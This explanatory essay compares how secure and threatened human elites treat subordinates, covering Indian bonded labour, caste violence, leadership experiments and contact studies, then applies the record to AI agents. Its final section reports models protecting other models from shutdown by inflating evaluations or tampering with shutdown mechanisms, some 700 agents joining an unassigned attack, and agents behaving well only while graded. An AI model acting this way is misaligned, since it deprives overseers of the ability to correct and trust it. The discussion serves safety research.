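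In *Bonded Histories* (1990), the historian Gyan Prakash disputed accounts that trace bondage to a loan. He studied the *kamias*, bound labourers in southern Bihar, in eastern India, whose masters gave them money or grain when they married. Prakash argued that in earlier times this gift had renewed an existing dependence rooted in rank, land and ritual. British officials assumed that people are naturally free and lose their freedom by contract, so they interpreted the gift as a loan and the labourer as a debtor. Courts and administrators then treated the relationship as one of debt, and so helped to make debt its basis.

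If Prakash is right, there was no earlier time when the worker was free, so asking how a free worker fell into debt is the wrong place to begin. His argument would also help explain why cancelling debts has not been enough to end bondage. India's parliament cancelled bonded labourers' debts in 1976, but gave most of them no land or other means of living through the slack months. Breman's evidence on crops and town life is better than Prakash's argument at explaining why masters stopped feeding their workers. Hunger also gave landlords a hold on labourers, whatever officials called the tie.

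### A Malaysian village after the combine harvester

Breman had to reconstruct much of the old system from memories and records, and old people may remember patrons as more generous than they were. The political scientist James Scott watched patronage shrink within a few years. From 1978 to 1980 he lived in Sedaka, his name for a Malay village of about seventy families on the rice plain of Kedah in north-western Malaysia. In earlier work on south-east Asian peasants, which Anderson and colleagues quote, Scott had argued that villages commonly ensured everyone a living, often "at the cost of a loss of status and autonomy".

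New irrigation in the early 1970s allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year, and at first almost everyone gained. Poor families had twice as much transplanting and harvesting to do, and better-off farmers badly needed their labor when the rice ripened. On top of wages, farmers gave their workers gifts of grain, which the farmers regarded as *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires. They also lent workers money before the season and invited them to feasts. In the second half of the decade, contractors brought in combine harvesters. By 1980 the machines were cutting about four-fifths of the region's rice, and poor families had lost much of their income from harvesting and from gleaning leftover grain.

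The gifts, loans and feasts then dwindled. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott described how richer villagers explained this by saying that the poor were lazy, dishonest or not really poor. They told stories about a man named Razak, who begged and cheated. The poor told stories about a landowner nicknamed Haji Broom, who had supposedly swept up other people's land through unscrupulous lending. Both sides still professed the rule that the rich should help the deserving poor, but the rich weakened it by redefining who deserved help, so that they had to give less.

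Some women who transplanted rice tried to boycott farmers who had hired the machines. The boycott collapsed after the farmers spread word that they would bring in workers from outside. Other villagers resisted more quietly, by pilfering rice, working slowly or damaging reputations. Villagers could embarrass a stingy farmer, but they could no longer ruin his crop by refusing to harvest it.

Scott's evidence comes from one village, and its richer farmers were not a closed hereditary elite. They were Malay Muslims like their poorer neighbours, and often their relatives. Adam Smith expected such closeness to produce sympathy. If shared religion and kinship could not sustain charity once the rich stopped needing labour, a caste barrier is unlikely to have done better. But population and rents had also risen, and the state had begun to distribute grants through the ruling party, which gave local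 leaders another way to reward their followers. Scott could show that charity fell after the machines arrived, though he had no similar village without machines for comparison.

### Violence against Dalits

Superiors who no longer feed their subordinates may still demand deference from them. In India, Dalits are the most exposed to this. They are members of the castes that other Hindus once treated as untouchable. The constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, and the government classes these castes as Scheduled Castes and reserves legislative seats, university places and public jobs for them. A 1989 law usually called the Atrocities Act created special offences for abuses against Dalits or members of tribal groups, such as driving them from their land or forcing them into bonded labour.

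Police across India registered 55,698 crimes against Scheduled Castes in 2024, down from 57,789 in 2023, according to the latest official figures from the National Crime Records Bureau, reported in Rediff's *Delhi's Crime Rate Against Scheduled Castes Lower Than National Average* (2026). The 2024 rate was 27.7 crimes for every 100,000 members of these castes. SCC Online's *More Convictions, Fewer Arrests* (2026) gives the narrower count of cases under the Atrocities Act, which rose from 45,995 in 2020 to 53,372 in 2023 and then fell to 48,669.

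The fall in 2024 may not mean that Dalits were safer. India replaced its criminal code that year, and the bureau advises caution in comparing the figures with earlier ones, according to CEDA, a data centre at Ashoka University. The Wire reported that all recorded crime fell by 6 per cent, while crimes against Scheduled Castes fell by 3.6 per cent. Jarwal's *What the NCRB 2024 Data Says About the Lives of Dalit Women* reports that crimes against Dalit women rose. When a case involves several offences, the bureau records only the one with the heaviest penalty, so a rape that ends in murder counts only as murder, as People's Archive of Rural India's *Crime in India 2021* points out. Many other crimes never reach the police because victims fear reprisals or expect officers to side with the attacker.

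Outside enforcement has grown stronger but is very slow. Courts convicted someone in 5,192 cases under the Act in 2024, about twice as many as in 2020, when the pandemic closed many courts. Over the same years, cases awaiting trial rose from 177,379 to 287,694. Police send most cases to court, but Jarwal puts the conviction rate at about 33 per cent.

Much of the violence punishes Dalits for acting as equals. Dalit men have been attacked for riding a horse at their own wedding, wearing a moustache or sitting cross-legged in front of men of higher caste. A government commission reported in 1997 that Dalits' attempts to organise or claim their rights had led to killings, rapes and looting. The attackers seem to have feared losing the difference between themselves and people they considered inferior. They had little reason to fear becoming Dalits, since caste passes by birth.

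Sharma (2015), in *Caste-based crimes and economic status*, tested whether violence against lower castes rises as they catch up economically with upper castes. For each of 415 districts, Sharma calculated spending per person among Scheduled Castes and tribes as a share of upper-caste spending. Sharma then compared each district with itself across two five-year periods, 2001 to 2005 and 2006 to 2010, which removes the effect of anything that did not change, such as a long history of bad relations or a police force that always ignored complaints.

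Sharma found that a 10 per cent rise in the ratio of Dalits' spending to upper castes' spending went with about 3 per cent more recorded crime against the lower groups. The ratio can rise because Dalits spend more or because upper castes spend less. When Sharma separated the two, Dalits' own spending had no reliable relationship with crime, while a 10 per cent rise in upper-caste spending went with 3.4 per cent less crime. The extra crime may therefore not be a backlash against Dalits' success.

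Robbery, arson and similar offences varied with the economic gap, but murder, rape, kidnapping and assault did not. The mostly non-violent offences of humiliation and exclusion did not either, and Sharma thinks they are too routine to depend on a family's fortunes. Sharma suggests that when upper castes' own position worsens, they take out their frustration on Dalits and take their property. On that reading, insecurity about status made this elite harsher, although its members had no prospect of trading places with their victims. But the statistics do not show who committed the crimes, so the upper-caste families that lost income may not be the ones responsible.

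Bhowmick, Dasgupta and Pal (2024), in *Within-Group Inequality and Caste-Based Crimes in India*, argue that groups with more internal inequality have more influence over the police and the courts, because their richest members do most to win it. In state figures from selected years between 2005 and 2021, greater inequality among Scheduled Castes went with more recorded crimes against them and a higher conviction rate. Greater inequality among other Hindus went with fewer recorded crimes against Scheduled Castes and a lower conviction rate. Once they allowed for inequality within each group, the gap between the groups no longer mattered.

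By their explanation, a rise in recorded crime can be good news if it shows that the police have begun to record what Dalits tell them. Sharma's method removes only under-reporting that stayed the same in each district, so improved policing could affect those results too. Bhowmick and colleagues used state-level data, which can hide differences between districts, and covered later years, so they have not shown that Sharma's findings for 2001 to 2010 were wrong. A large survey of victims would help settle the matter. The India Human Development Survey asked households in 2005 whether anyone had robbed, attacked or threatened them, but it did not record the attacker's caste.

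## Experiments on secure and threatened power

Sharma's figures suggested that upper castes in India committed more crimes against the people below them when their own fortunes declined, but police records cannot show who committed the crimes. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving people power in a laboratory and deciding at random whose power is secure. If leaders who could lose their position then behave differently from those who could not, the cause is either insecurity or chance. But the power is trivial and lasts only about an hour.

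### Leaders who might lose their place

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, reported five experiments on secure and threatened power. Some participants learned that they would lead a small group, direct its work, evaluate its members and divide the payment at the end. Others learned the same, but also that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. The rest joined groups of equals.

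Participants also answered questions about why they might want high rank, according to *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), a later account of this research. People who strongly wanted to dominate agreed with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going". People who wanted prestige liked others to admire them and ask for their advice.

The experimenter then mentioned, as if in passing, that one member of the group was especially good at the task. This person could help the group succeed but could also replace the leader. The leaders had to make one of these decisions:

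- In a puzzle-building task, they could make the skilled member the director, the builder or the timer, who only held the stopwatch.
- When more people had supposedly turned up than the task needed, they could recommend sending home the skilled member or an inept one.
- When they had clues that would help the group, they could pass on all of them, some or none.

Most leaders did what was best for the group. The exceptions were people who strongly wanted to dominate and had also heard that they might lose their position. They gave the skilled member the stopwatch, sent that person home instead of the inept one, and kept most of the best clues to themselves. Equally domineering people whose position was safe did none of this, and neither did people who mainly wanted prestige, whether or not their position was safe.

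The selfish behaviour also disappeared when the leaders believed their group was competing against another. They then saw the skilled member as an ally. A feudal lord who needed his people's help against a neighbouring lord was in a similar position, although he might also have used the war to demand more from them.

Maner and Case concluded that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power does. If so, the prediction that security erodes protective norms is backwards, at least for people who like to dominate.

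### Keeping subordinates apart

In 2014, Charleen Case and Jon Maner tested whether threatened leaders also stop their subordinates from forming alliances, as dominant male chimpanzees do when they charge at two rivals who are grooming each other. In one of their four experiments, leaders decided how many messages group members could exchange. In another, they could put the skilled member in a room alone, although the experimenters had told them the group would do better if everyone worked together. Leaders could also choose a way of working that kept conversation to the task or one that let people get to know each other. They could also pair the skilled member with someone whose personality supposedly clashed with that person's.

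Kellogg Insight's *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams* (2015) describes a study of undergraduates whose group would win more prizes if it scored better on a verbal task. Domineering leaders who could lose their position isolated the skilled member, while those with a secure position did not. Some leaders were therefore willing to reduce the prizes they would later share out.

Other threatened leaders preferred to watch a rival closely. *On keeping your enemies close* reports three experiments in which leaders with a strong wish to dominate sought to be near the person who threatened their power, but only when that power was unstable. Maner and Case report that in one of these, domineering leaders put their chairs about five inches from a skilled subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals. The more they worried that the subordinate would outperform them, the closer they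 sat.

In all these studies, the threatened leaders acted against the most able subordinate and left less skilled people alone. The closest historical parallel is therefore elites that punished subordinates who were rising or organising, as in the violence against Dalits who act as equals and Virginia's ban on black preaching after Nat Turner's revolt. The studies offer much less guidance on how a landlord who feels threatened would treat a labourer who is no threat to him.

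### What the secure leaders were not offered

The secure leaders' good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had little to gain by behaving badly. Sending away the best puzzle-builder would only have hurt their group. Maner and Case had predicted good behaviour because a secure leader did not have to choose between rank and the group's success. A landlord sure of his position still has to choose between his income and his tenants', because every extra rupee of rent comes from them. The experiments show that removing a leader's fear removes one motive for harm, but they did not test whether a leader with nothing to fear would take more of the money.

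Some experiments let leaders enrich themselves at their followers' expense, but do not vary how secure the leaders are. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues randomly assigned 177 business students to lead one or three other students and let them choose among three or four ways to divide real money. Leaders with four options could earn up to €18.50 each, and the least a follower could receive was 50 cents. Leaders with three options could earn at most €13.50, and each follower received at least €6.50. Nothing threatened the leaders' position, yet those who could take more at their followers' expense tended to do so. Secure leaders can evidently be greedy, but the study had no insecure leaders for comparison, so it cannot show whether security made them more or less greedy.

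Giurge and colleagues also describe a 2008 study by Michel Handgraaf and others, in which people dividing money with another person generally became more self-interested as they gained power over that person. The effect weakened when the other person was entirely powerless, perhaps because complete helplessness makes people feel more responsible than mere weakness does. This gives some support to Hume's view that compassion can survive toward creatures who cannot resist and so cannot enforce justice. But the players met a powerless person only once, while slaveholders dealt with powerless people every day and depended on their work.

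### False alarms for real money

Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, studied another way of holding on to power, frightening people into cooperating. They paid participants according to their decisions and did not deceive them about the rules. Groups of three played 20 rounds. In each round, one privileged player received 80 lab dollars and the other two received 50 each, with ten lab dollars worth one real dollar. Players could put money into a common fund, which grew by half and was then divided equally. Each lab dollar contributed returned only half a lab dollar to the contributor, but the group as a whole gained.

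Each round also carried a risk of disaster, which would wipe out everyone's earnings from that round and the one before. Contributions to the fund reduced the risk. For example, a group contribution of 80 lab dollars cut a 50 per cent risk to 10 per cent. Nobody knew the true risk in advance. The computer announced a figure, which any player could secretly pay to raise or lower, at one lab dollar for every five percentage points. This did not change the true risk.

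To keep the position, the privileged player had to hold on to more money than the other two combined. A privileged player who kept all 80 lab dollars would still lose the position if the others kept 45 each. This gave the privileged player a reason to make the others spend money on defending the group, and a false alarm was a cheap way to do it. In the first study, privileged players spent an average of two lab dollars a round on raising the announced risk. This led the other two to contribute about 3.1 more in total, of which 1.55 went to the privileged player through the fund.

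The second study, with 96 participants, compared this contest with a version in which the computer reassigned the privileged position at random, about as often as players had lost it in the first study. The results were as follows:

| | Players compete for the position | The computer reassigns it at random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money the privileged player spent on raising the alarm | 2.3% | 1.7% |
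| Share the other players spent on raising the alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Average contribution to the common fund | 38% | 50% |
| Rounds that ended in disaster | 24% | 15% |

Rivalry made privileged players more deceptive and the whole group less cooperative. In the random version, privileged players lost their position about as often but could do nothing to keep it. The comparison therefore suggests that leaders misbehave when misbehaviour helps them stay in power. A planter who feared a revolt might think he could prevent it by terrorising his slaves, but he could not prevent a fall in the price of cotton that way.

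Even when nobody could compete for the position, the privileged player spent a larger share on raising the alarm than the others did. Barclay and Benard thought this was unlikely to be a well-meant lie to protect the group, because the alarms did not significantly increase the group's earnings, and people who contributed little to the fund tended to raise more alarms.

### Managers who fear for their jobs

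Most of the experiments on domineering leaders came from Maner's laboratory and used similar instructions. Other researchers have reached related results with other methods, which is reassuring, but they measured attitudes and behaviour at work, not the sabotage of a talented rival.

*Antecedents of leaders' power sharing* (Feenstra, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) found across five studies that leaders in unstable positions were less willing to share power because they distrusted their subordinates. The effect was stronger towards senior subordinates, who presumably posed a greater threat. *Macht en leiderschap* (Feenstra, Stoker and Walter, 2022), a later overview, reported that the harm from insecure power was greatest among leaders high in social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. That preference is probably common in hereditary elites. If so, insecurity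 would affect them more than it affects the average manager.

Rice Business' *Unstable leaders mistrust coworkers* describes similar findings by Marlon Mooijman. Participants imagined being a vice-president of sales, and some learned that the firm was about to move them to another division. Those who felt less secure trusted their co-workers less, whether or not the firm had given a reason for the move. Managers in real firms who thought their jobs were unstable were also more likely to express distrust of their subordinates.

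Distrust can lead to mistreatment. In *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) report two field studies and a scenario experiment in which leaders who feared losing power acted more in their own interest, especially in competitive workplaces. *Fear is the path to the dark side* (2026) reports a scenario experiment with 365 leaders and a field study of 546 leaders and 1,718 of their subordinates. In both, leaders who feared losing power were more abusive, and the link was stronger among those who readily manipulated others.

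The field studies do not show whether managers' fear came before their abuse of staff. A manager who bullies staff has good reason to expect complaints and dismissal, so abuse may cause fear as well as result from it. The scenario experiments avoid this problem, but they mostly record what people say they would do in an imagined job.

Scheepers, Röell and Ellemers (2015), in *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless*, told 80 students that they would design a house with a partner, as either chief designer or assistant. Some were told that the roles would stay fixed, and others that the roles might change halfway through. Each student then gave a short speech to a webcam while instruments recorded heart activity and blood pressure, which are hard to fake. Chief designers who might lose their role showed more of the pattern that physiologists associate with threat,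 in which the heart pumps less blood and the vessels resist its flow more. Assistants who might be promoted showed a more energetic pattern. Assistants with no prospect of change showed signs of disengaging from the task.

The study did not measure how anyone treated a partner, and the partner did not exist. But the assistants' reaction may matter for protective norms. People who see no chance of changing their position may contest it less, so their superiors would have less resistance to consider.

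According to earlier research that Scheepers and colleagues summarise, power made people more ready to act only when they had obtained it fairly. When the procedure was unfair, the powerless became more ready to act, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of revolt. A secure elite therefore has a reason to persuade everyone, including itself, that it deserves its rank, and many of the religious and legal texts that elites wrote served this purpose.

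Security can also make leaders reckless. In an experiment that Maner and Case describe, leaders whose position was safe took more risks in a balloon-inflating game, while ambitious leaders who could lose their position became cautious. The players risked only their own winnings, but landlords and rulers often risk their subordinates' food. A secure elite's boldness could therefore do great harm to the people below it, even if the elite bore them no ill will.

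### What an hour in charge can show

These experiments are a poor guide to inherited rank for several reasons. In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) complained that many experiments gave participants clues about the behaviour the researchers expected. A participant who reads that roles in the group may change, then hears that one member is unusually talented, can guess what the study is about. Barclay and Benard's game is less open to this objection because players spent their own earnings and the instructions avoided loaded words such as "manipulation".

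Maner and Case's results also depend on a combination of personality and circumstance. The striking findings come from the fraction of participants who both had a strong wish to dominate and were in an insecure position. The wish to dominate was correlated with the wish for prestige, at about 0.30 to 0.65. Many participants must have wanted both, so the contrast between the two kinds of leader depends on separating the motives statistically.

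The more serious problem is that no leader in these studies was secure in the sense that matters for the prediction. A student with a "stable" position would be an ordinary student again after the experiment and might be someone else's subordinate in the next one. On Binmore's account of fairness as insurance, that student still had good reason to treat subordinates well. An hour-long experiment cannot reproduce a planter's confidence that his children would never be slaves. The experiments therefore cannot show how people treat subordinates when they have no prospect of trading places with them. They better support the narrower claim that fear of losing rank makes some people harm subordinates, even when the rank is worth almost nothing.

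Laboratory experiments resemble hereditary rule more closely than offices or parliaments do in one respect, because random assignment, like birth, gives power to people who did not seek it. Maner told Kellogg Insight that people who crave power tend to put themselves forward for leadership. Heirs need not crave it, so landed families may contain no larger a share of domineering people than the general population. It is mildly encouraging that most randomly chosen leaders served their group. But heirs, unlike students, grow up giving orders and hearing why their family deserves to give them.

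### Games with high-caste players

Experiments in Indian villages can include people who inherited a rank their families had held for generations. *Spite and Development* (Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade 2008) reports a trust game played in Uttar Pradesh, one of the poorest parts of India. In a trust game, one player can hand money to another in the hope of getting a share of the larger sum that results. Players in this version could then pay to reduce the other person's earnings. A large majority did this to players who had cooperated, even though it cost them money and increased inequality, whereas players in many such games elsewhere use this option against cheats.

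Fehr and colleagues called this spite, meaning a wish to make someone else poorer simply to come out ahead. In their other games, high-caste people seemed more willing than low-caste people to reduce someone else's earnings, whether to get ahead of that person or to catch up. The researchers thought this might be partly because a culture of extreme hierarchy encourages people to care about status. Although their caste rank was secure from birth, these players evidently still cared about who was ahead.

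In *Caste and Punishment* (2009), Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr asked who would pay to punish harm done to someone else. In their game, one player could betray another's trust, and a third player, who had lost nothing, could spend money to reduce the betrayer's earnings. Low-caste players were much less willing than high-caste players to punish the betrayer when the victim belonged to their own caste. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, education and political participation.

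Hoff and colleagues interpreted the gap as a cultural difference in concern for one's own community. Another possibility is that low-caste people have learned to avoid quarrels because quarrelling can get them beaten or lose them work. Either way, high-caste villagers can expect their own people to defend them, and low-caste villagers have less reason to expect this. A landlord who cheats one low-caste labourer therefore has less to fear from the others. The comparison covers only how each caste defends its own members, so we cannot infer from it whether high-caste players would pay to protect a Dalit.

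High-caste men's sensitivity to slights appeared in another game. Karla Hoff, Benjamin Brooks and Priyanka Pandey had 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages play repeatedly in pairs, as Hoff describes in Ideas for India. To use invented figures, suppose each man can choose a safe option that always pays 3, or a joint venture that pays each man 6 if both choose it and nothing to a man who chooses it alone. Both men do best if each trusts the other to join. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014), high-caste men were 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to keep trying after a partner had failed to join them. The researchers concluded that high-caste men took the loss as an insult.

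These games have the advantage of using real hereditary rank, but researchers cannot assign caste at random. High- and low-caste villagers differ in upbringing, land and experience of violence, and controlling for wealth and schooling does not remove all of these differences. All the players also came from Uttar Pradesh, where cooperation is unusually difficult, and the results might be different in southern India. None of the games changed how secure the high-caste players felt, so they show some traits of a long-established elite but not which of those traits security caused.

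### Rich pupils and poor classmates

Tocqueville thought that people in a society of fixed ranks feel little for those unlike themselves. If he was right, bringing the ranks together might increase sympathy without making the elite any less secure. The economist Gautam Rao tested something close to this in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019). In 2007 Delhi required many expensive private schools to give a fifth of their new places to poor children for free. Rao could compare pupils who had entered just before the change, and had no poor classmates, with pupils who entered just after it and had some.

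Rao compared these year groups, and schools that had adopted the rule at different times. Some schools also put pupils into study groups by alphabetical order of first name, so chance decided which rich children worked closely with poor ones. Rich pupils with poor classmates were more likely to volunteer for a charity, shared more money in experimental games, including with other rich children, and were more willing to go to play dates with poor children. Personal contact in the study groups accounted for much of the change.

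Rao also ran a relay race with cash prizes. Rich pupils chose between a fast runner from a poor family and a slower one from a rich family as their teammate, knowing that they would spend time together afterwards. Almost a third chose the slower rich child when the prize was 50 rupees, but only 6 per cent did when it was 500 rupees. Having poor classmates reduced this discrimination by about 12 percentage points. It also lowered rich pupils' test scores slightly in English but hardly changed them in Hindi or mathematics, so they became more generous with little harm to their schoolwork.

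The change in the rich pupils is good evidence that people can become more generous to those below them without any prospect of changing places. Having poor classmates did not make the rich pupils any more likely to become poor. But their sympathy came after the government forced the schools to admit poor children, which the schools would not otherwise have done.

The kind of contact also seems to have mattered. Many wealthy families in Delhi employ poor people as cooks, cleaners and drivers, so children without poor classmates had still met poor people as servants. Children in the mixed schools also met them as classmates who followed the same rules and took the same tests. Planters' children grew up among enslaved people too, and most became slaveholders when they inherited.

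### Cricket with and against other castes

Matt Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) separated contact between teammates from contact between opponents more directly. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in rural Uttar Pradesh and organised cricket leagues that lasted about a month. He randomly assigned the men to play or to join a comparison group. He also randomised whether a player's teammates came from his own caste or from several, and which castes his team faced.

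Men who had played alongside other castes made more friends in those castes. They also showed less favouritism towards their own caste when voting on who should receive rewards, and traded more efficiently with other castes in an exercise that Lowe arranged. Men who had played against other castes generally had fewer friends in them and traded less efficiently. Both groups had met under the same rules, on the same pitches and for the same number of weeks, so contact alone did not produce goodwill, which depended on whether the men won and lost together.

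Lowe's leagues put men of different castes on an equal footing, which few hereditary elites have done willingly. A landlord and his tenant meet often, but their interests usually conflict when they settle the rent, and the landlord also decides what happens if they disagree. They share a goal, as teammates do, only where the landlord takes part of the crop and both want a good harvest, and even then they must divide it.

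## How far the record applies to AI agents sure of lasting superiority

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own. Most current ones run on a language model, which learns to write by predicting human text. Nobody has yet built an agent that is sure of lasting superiority over people, so the historical record applies only by analogy. A landlord who takes part of the crop still needs a tenant to grow it, whereas AI agents that could do every kind of work better than people might need nobody. Those who draw the analogy disagree about which humans to compare with AI.

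### Conquerors, farmers, dictators and idle landowners

Conquest is good evidence of how quickly power can change hands but weak evidence about protective norms, because conquerors and conquered seldom shared any to begin with. Writers who expect disaster from AI often cite Cortés and Pizarro, who took over empires with small forces, and British settlers in Australia, who seized land from people whose institutions they hardly recognised. These writers usually infer that a more capable AI could ignore people's wishes without hating them. People who collect such examples are also looking for cases that went wrong, so even a long list cannot show how often the strong restrain themselves.

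The sultans of Egypt bought the Mamluks abroad as boys, converted them to Islam and trained them as loyal soldiers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power, and they ruled for 267 years. Writers on AI cite them as servants who replaced their masters despite being trained to obey, though some add that Cairo prospered under them. Having been slaves themselves, the Mamluks could imagine a slave's life better than planters could. They still bought boys, because in principle only former slaves could join the ruling class.

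Humans' treatment of animals is a closer match for the question, since no farmer expects to end up in the position of their livestock. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose a "Shepherd Test" based on this relationship. It would place a capable AI among weaker agents to see whether it cares for them, controls them, uses them for its own ends and can justify doing so. In one proposed setting, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet, and earns rewards only for running the house well. Bouneffouf and colleagues have not run the test. Oddly, an AI passes by scoring high on using and controlling weaker agents and on protecting itself, but its care score must fall within a middle range. They write that an AI that passed would avoid domesticating humans, but under their formula it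 could pass while treating people roughly as a considerate farmer treats cattle.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI that seized power would be less bad than a human who did, partly because people willing to seize power are probably more self-obsessed than most, and some would be vengeful or sadistic. This reason applies less to the elites in the historical record, most of whom were born to power and did not have to seek it. An AI to which people gradually handed control would resemble an heir more than a usurper.

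Other writers make the reverse comparison, with people as the idle aristocracy and AI agents as the workforce. People would own the land and companies and live on the returns, much as landowners lived on rents. Sceptics reply that Europe's landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics when industrialisation began, yet lost their dominance as new kinds of property grew faster than land. Others point out that many noble families are still rich. The zamindars of Bengal may be a better parallel. They kept their titles and their fixed rents, but their permanent tenants kept most of the gain when the price of rice rose. Human owners who could not tell what their AI agents were producing might likewise live comfortably on a shrinking share of the output.

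The comparison can also be reversed, with people as the hereditary elite and AI agents as subordinates who are no more secure than any others. In that case, the record of how secure elites treated people below them is a guide to AI agents' conduct only if people lose their position above AI agents.

### Would the old protections hold?

Much of the care in the historical record depended on elites needing labour. Landlords in south Gujarat fed their *halis* through the slack months for as long as they wanted servants, and the richer farmers in Scott's Malaysian village cut their gifts once machines could bring in the harvest. People would lose this protection if their work had no value to AI agents, though probably gradually, since agents would need people to build and repair machines for some time.

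Elites also committed many of their worst cruelties to get labour out of people. A sugar planter with good enough machines would have had no reason to make anyone work eighteen hours a day. People living under secure AI agents would therefore have less to fear from overwork than from neglect, or from displacement by agents that wanted their land and energy. If AI agents produced a thousand times what people needed, supporting everyone would take only 0.1 per cent of output. Even a slight regard for people would then be enough for the agents to support them, but wealth does not create that regard.

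The replacement rule is less encouraging. Owners spared slaves when it was expensive to buy another, and copying a trained AI system costs very little. Even with a long time horizon, an agent that could replace a human worker with a copy of itself would be in much the same position as a Jamaican planter while the slave ships were still arriving. The exception would be anything that only people can supply. Agents that valued human company for its own sake, for example, would have a reason to keep people healthy, though not necessarily free.

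Whether an outside power could enforce people's claims depends on how many powerful AI systems there are. No court could compel a single system that was stronger than every government. If there were several, one might protect people against another, much as a second ruling family in Sierra Leone gave a chief some reason to govern better. But AI systems might side with each other instead. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) recounts an incident this year in which roughly 700 agents joined an attack that was not part of their assigned work. The evaluation group METR found that they had joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". The paper also summarises tests in which human operators were the outside enforcers. All eight leading models protected another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluations or tampering with the shutdown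 mechanism.

The magistrates of Saint-Domingue could not rely on slaves' testimony, but for now operators can record everything an AI agent does, and often much of its written reasoning. The rules around agents also seem to matter. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) put language-model agents in government posts under different structures of authority, and an independent judge scored 28,112 segments of transcript for rule-breaking and abuse. Leaving aside models whose scores had reached the limit of the scale, the structure of authority affected corruption more than the choice of model did. This is encouraging for people who design checks on AI agents, as long as the agents cannot rewrite the checks.

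It is harder to say whether AI agents are enough like people to feel the kind of sympathy Tocqueville described. They have never been hungry or had a childhood, but language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people have felt. An agent might predict a person's distress better than Madame de Sévigné could imagine a Breton rebel's, but that would not show sympathy, since a torturer also needs to know what hurts.

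Cassel and colleagues tested something like sympathy between AI models. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, to design experiments on 66 other models, of kinds that might harm the subjects if models have welfare. Opus voiced more concern for subjects with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. Size predicted concern better than ability did. When the task was to make a false promise to a very small model, Opus reasoned that lying to it was not "a meaningful ethical issue". Showing more concern for larger models may be sensible, because they may be more likely to have welfare. But an agent that ranked people on a similar scale might one day rank them low.

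In another test, a second agent's label also affected how often Opus gave it resources. Opus did so 51 per cent of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5, a rival company's model, labelled as another Opus, and 15 per cent of the time when it was another Opus labelled as GPT-5.5. Cassel and colleagues stress that behaviour that looks like concern may have other causes. Still, the pattern resembles the sympathy Tocqueville described, which was limited to members of one's own caste.

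Even a superior who cares may not know how to help. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who sincerely serve ants. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies. In another, the humans understand infectious disease but may take only actions that ants can recognise, and a fungus destroys many colonies. In a third, a council decides what ants would want if they understood physics, and its engineers build the ants a spaceship. Conitzer finds no arrangement that is completely satisfactory for the ants. This would be paternalism in good faith, since the superiors would set the terms only because the ants could not. He notes that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. People can also argue with AI systems in words, which ants cannot do with us.

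The possibility of revolt protected England's poor better than it protected slaves. AI agents sure of their superiority would not fear revolt, so people would lose a source of bargaining power but might also escape the terror that elites used in response to revolts. People would also gain nothing by working slowly, because a superior who does not need the work loses nothing when it is delayed. The more dangerous period may come earlier, while agents are powerful but people can still switch them off. In Maner and Mead's experiments, domineering leaders undermined able subordinates only when the leaders' own position was in doubt. Whether AI agents would behave the same way is unknown.

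### Values from training

The human elites in the record had reasons for restraint besides the fear of changing places, but these elites were all products of human evolution. Davidson thinks AI systems may be kinder because their values have a different origin. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful and considerate, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches a child. If that works, an agent's good conduct would not depend on fear of losing its position, so it would continue even once that position was secure.

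Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI development with dog breeding. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and remove those that attack people, and developers decide which systems to release. The essay concedes that domestication is superficial, since dogs still bite. It also reports the opposing view of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks that competition between companies and between armies is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Well-meaning developers can lose customers to rivals whose agents are more ruthless, which is the same argument Sutch made about scrupulous cotton planters.

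Language models also learn from human moral writing, which includes Seneca's letter on slaves and two centuries of arguments against slavery, but also Ruffin's opinion in *State v. Mann*. Developers reinforce some of what a model learns and discourage the rest, so a protective norm could survive without any prospect of role reversal. The Quakers who freed their slaves and the rich pupils in Delhi are human examples of such norms, though a church meeting had applied pressure in the first case and a government in the second.

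Davidson acknowledges weak points in his case. An AI that had seized power would be one whose training had already failed in some way. Future agents may also get most of their training from automated tasks with automated scores, which could teach them to do only what a task strictly requires, and that rarely includes consideration for bystanders.

The standard objection goes further, holding that training shapes what an AI system does in the situations that arise in training. An agent that has learned to be considerate to people would behave the same as one that has learned to be considerate only while people are grading it, until the grading stopped. Developers cannot train an agent under the condition that matters most here, that nobody can ever correct it, because they can always correct it during training. They can simulate this condition, but the agent may notice the simulation.

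### Kings, managers and subagents

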